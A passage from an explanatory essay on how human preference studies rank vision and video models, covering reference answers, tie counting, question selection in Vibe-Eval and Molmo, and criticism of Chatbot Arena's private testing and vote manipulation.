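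References can also be wrong, and the researchers found errors even after reviewing each one twice. One published reference compares three methods on a graph, labelled "chance", "visual" and "audiovisual", but under the heading "visual" it describes "the audio method". A careful rater can work out what the writer meant, but a less careful one could mark down a correct answer for not matching the reference.

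To see how much the raters' knowledge mattered, the Reka team formed its own group of technical experts and gave difficult questions to those who knew the subject. These experts were very harsh, and on the hard questions they gave most models similar, almost random-looking results. Only GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Pro clearly stood out. This suggests that ordinary raters were giving credit for answers that sounded reasonable. However, the experts were colleagues of the people who wrote the questions and may have shared their idea of a good answer.

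Using a reference answer also limits which questions a study can include. Reka's team wrote questions with one objectively correct answer, which works for counting and reading tasks. But a question like "What do you see?" has many good answers, and a reference would make one of them the standard.

Deitke and colleagues handled the same problem with an "I don't know" button, which spares raters from guessing about a maths problem and needs no reference answer. But they removed those responses before ranking the models, so the ranking gives less weight to questions that people find hard to check. The button also doesn't help when a rater is confident but wrong. The two methods would work well together. Raters could first judge the answers with "I don't know" available, then judge again after seeing the reference answer. The change would show how much they had relied on the reference.

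### How ties change the scores

Suppose 100 people compare models A and B. Forty prefer A, twenty prefer B, twenty call it a tie and twenty say both are bad. If the researchers drop the last two groups, A wins 67% of the remaining votes and leads by 120 Elo points. If they instead split those groups evenly between the models, the same 100 responses give A 60% of the votes and a lead of 70 points.

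Dropping ties also discards information, because a high tie rate is a sign that two models are similar. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decided votes per pair. The median tie rate was 11.4%, and ties were more common between closely matched models. The study tried three ways of counting ties, and under all of them it still took thousands of judgements to separate nearly equal models.

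*Vibe-Eval* counts the weakest preferences as ties, which is a stricter rule than most. Under this rule, human raters tied the two answers on 71% of the ordinary questions and 77% of the hard ones. In the remaining comparisons, raters agreed with each other about 99% of the time, so people rarely have strong opposite views about the same two answers. This agreement rate excludes the roughly three-quarters of comparisons in which raters had no strong view, so it isn't comparable to the 0.72 from VisionArena, which includes slight preferences.

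A study has to decide separately how to count "both bad" votes. *MONET* counted "both are good" as a draw and discarded votes for "neither". Discarding those votes is reasonable for choosing the better of two caption writers, but it hides how often both failed.

Missing answers raise a similar problem. In *VibeVideoBench*, people compared only videos that the systems had delivered. One system, Argon, ranked fourth when the automatic scoring also left out failures. When each missing video counted as zero, Argon fell to seventh, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from ninth to sixth. An assistant that often fails to reply could benefit in the same way if people compare only completed answers.

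### Who chooses the questions

A test can still be unfair to some models when all of them see the same pictures, because the choice of pictures matters. Vibe-Eval has 269 questions, including a "hard" set of 100 that Reka's team wrote to defeat Reka Core, the company's largest model. The effect is visible in human raters' preferences.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
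| Reka Core | 1168 | 1009 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 974 | 1025 |

Reka Core led by 194 points on the ordinary questions and trailed by 16 on the hard ones. The reversal is probably due to how the team chose the hard questions, though harder questions might narrow the gap between any two models. Padlewski and colleagues warn that this makes Reka Core's results on the hard set artificially low. A company could make a rival look bad in the same way, by collecting questions that the rival's model had failed, even though every model would still receive the same image files.

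Molmo's results show a subtler version of the problem. In the Allen Institute's own study, Molmo-72B ranked second of 27 models, just behind GPT-4o and ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Chatbot Arena's ranking for English questions in November 2024, it trailed all three. Deitke and colleagues think the questions explain the difference, since theirs included many about counting and describing pictures, which Molmo does well.

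Molmo's training data may be another reason. Human annotators supplied much of it, and the researchers recruited the same workers to write the test questions as for their other annotation tasks. If the same people wrote both, Molmo may have been unusually well prepared for their phrasing and choice of pictures, even without anyone intending it. Independent question writers would have removed this doubt.

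The study also hid one of Molmo's distinctive features. Molmo can count by marking each object in the picture with a dot, but raters saw only the text of its answers. This helped to keep the comparison blind, since the dots would have made Molmo easy to recognise. It also kept raters from using the dots to check the count. Although every model received the same image file, they did not all process it in the same detail. The researchers let Molmo divide each picture into up to 12 pieces for the human study and up to 36 for most of the automatic tests. Differences in such settings can therefore affect a ranking even when all the models are shown the same images.

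For a second, smaller study, the Molmo team checked the questions by hand and used the same 500 for every pair of models. In *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did much the same with video. They collected questions from annotators, kept 450, favoring open-ended ones, and added 51 videos for the models to describe. Each pair of models seems to have been compared once on each of the 501 prompts, because 21 models form 210 pairs, and 210 times 501 is 105,210, which matches the reported total of just over 105,000 ratings.

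This design is fairer than drawing new questions for each pair, because no model can get an easier set of questions than another. But the 105,000 ratings are still not independent. If each model answered each question once, every answer appeared in 20 comparisons, and one bad answer could lose all of them. As with the 17 scenes in the earbud study, more ratings would not make up for too few questions, though 501 questions are a far better sample than 17 scenes.

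The preference for open-ended questions probably also affected the ranking. GPT-5 mini scored 1076 with the raters and the larger GPT-5 scored 1031, so we would expect people to prefer the smaller model about 56% of the time. GPT-5 had the higher average on the study's automatic tests, 70.6 to 65.0. People may have preferred GPT-5 mini's video descriptions, since it also scored higher on the automatic captioning test. A test with more short factual questions might have put the larger model ahead.

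These rankings are out of date because companies have since replaced most of the models. They are now useful mainly as evidence of how much the method matters. Newer models are no easier to rank. In October 2026, *VibeVideoBench* could not establish which of its top two systems, Astra and Opus, was better, even though they were 39 points apart.

### Private tests and rigged votes

Vibe-Eval uses a small fixed test partly because public voting sites can't control how hard the questions are and live votes are hard to compare over time. Other critics worry about the companies whose models are ranked. Their main studies concern Chatbot Arena's text rankings, but the vision ranking came from the same site and used the same kind of anonymous vote.

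In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that the site let some companies test many unreleased models privately and then choose which to publish. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. The highest of many scores is likely to be too high by chance. Molmo-72B's score on the vision ranking had a standard error of about 9 points. If 27 equally good models had errors of that size, the highest score would be about 18 points too high on average.

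The site's operators, by then called LMArena, replied that the study contained factual errors and that it is not unfair to a company if a rival chooses to submit more tests. They also said they publish scores only for models that companies release to the public. This answers part of the criticism, because if the chosen model starts again with fresh votes after its release, its earlier luck disappears. But companies also learn from private testing which style visitors like best, and a model tuned to that style keeps its advantage however many new votes come in.

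Critics could cite Llama 4 as an example. The version that did well on the site in April 2025 was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. The site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their rules.

Attackers can also manipulate the votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could identify the model behind an anonymous answer more than 95% of the time and then always vote for it. In a simulation, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking. The least-tested model in *VisionArena* received only 663 votes, so a small vision ranking would be an easier target than a large text one.

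Some of the site's developers worked on that study. The site already limited how often people could vote, blocked automated visitors and looked for suspicious voting patterns. The developers planned to add logins and more bot checks. These defences make an attack more difficult, but they can't make the answers harder to recognise. A study with hired raters avoids most of the risk, because outsiders can't join it and companies can't add votes. Such a study still relies on the researchers to choose the questions fairly, and in both Vibe-Eval and the Molmo studies they were ranking their own models.
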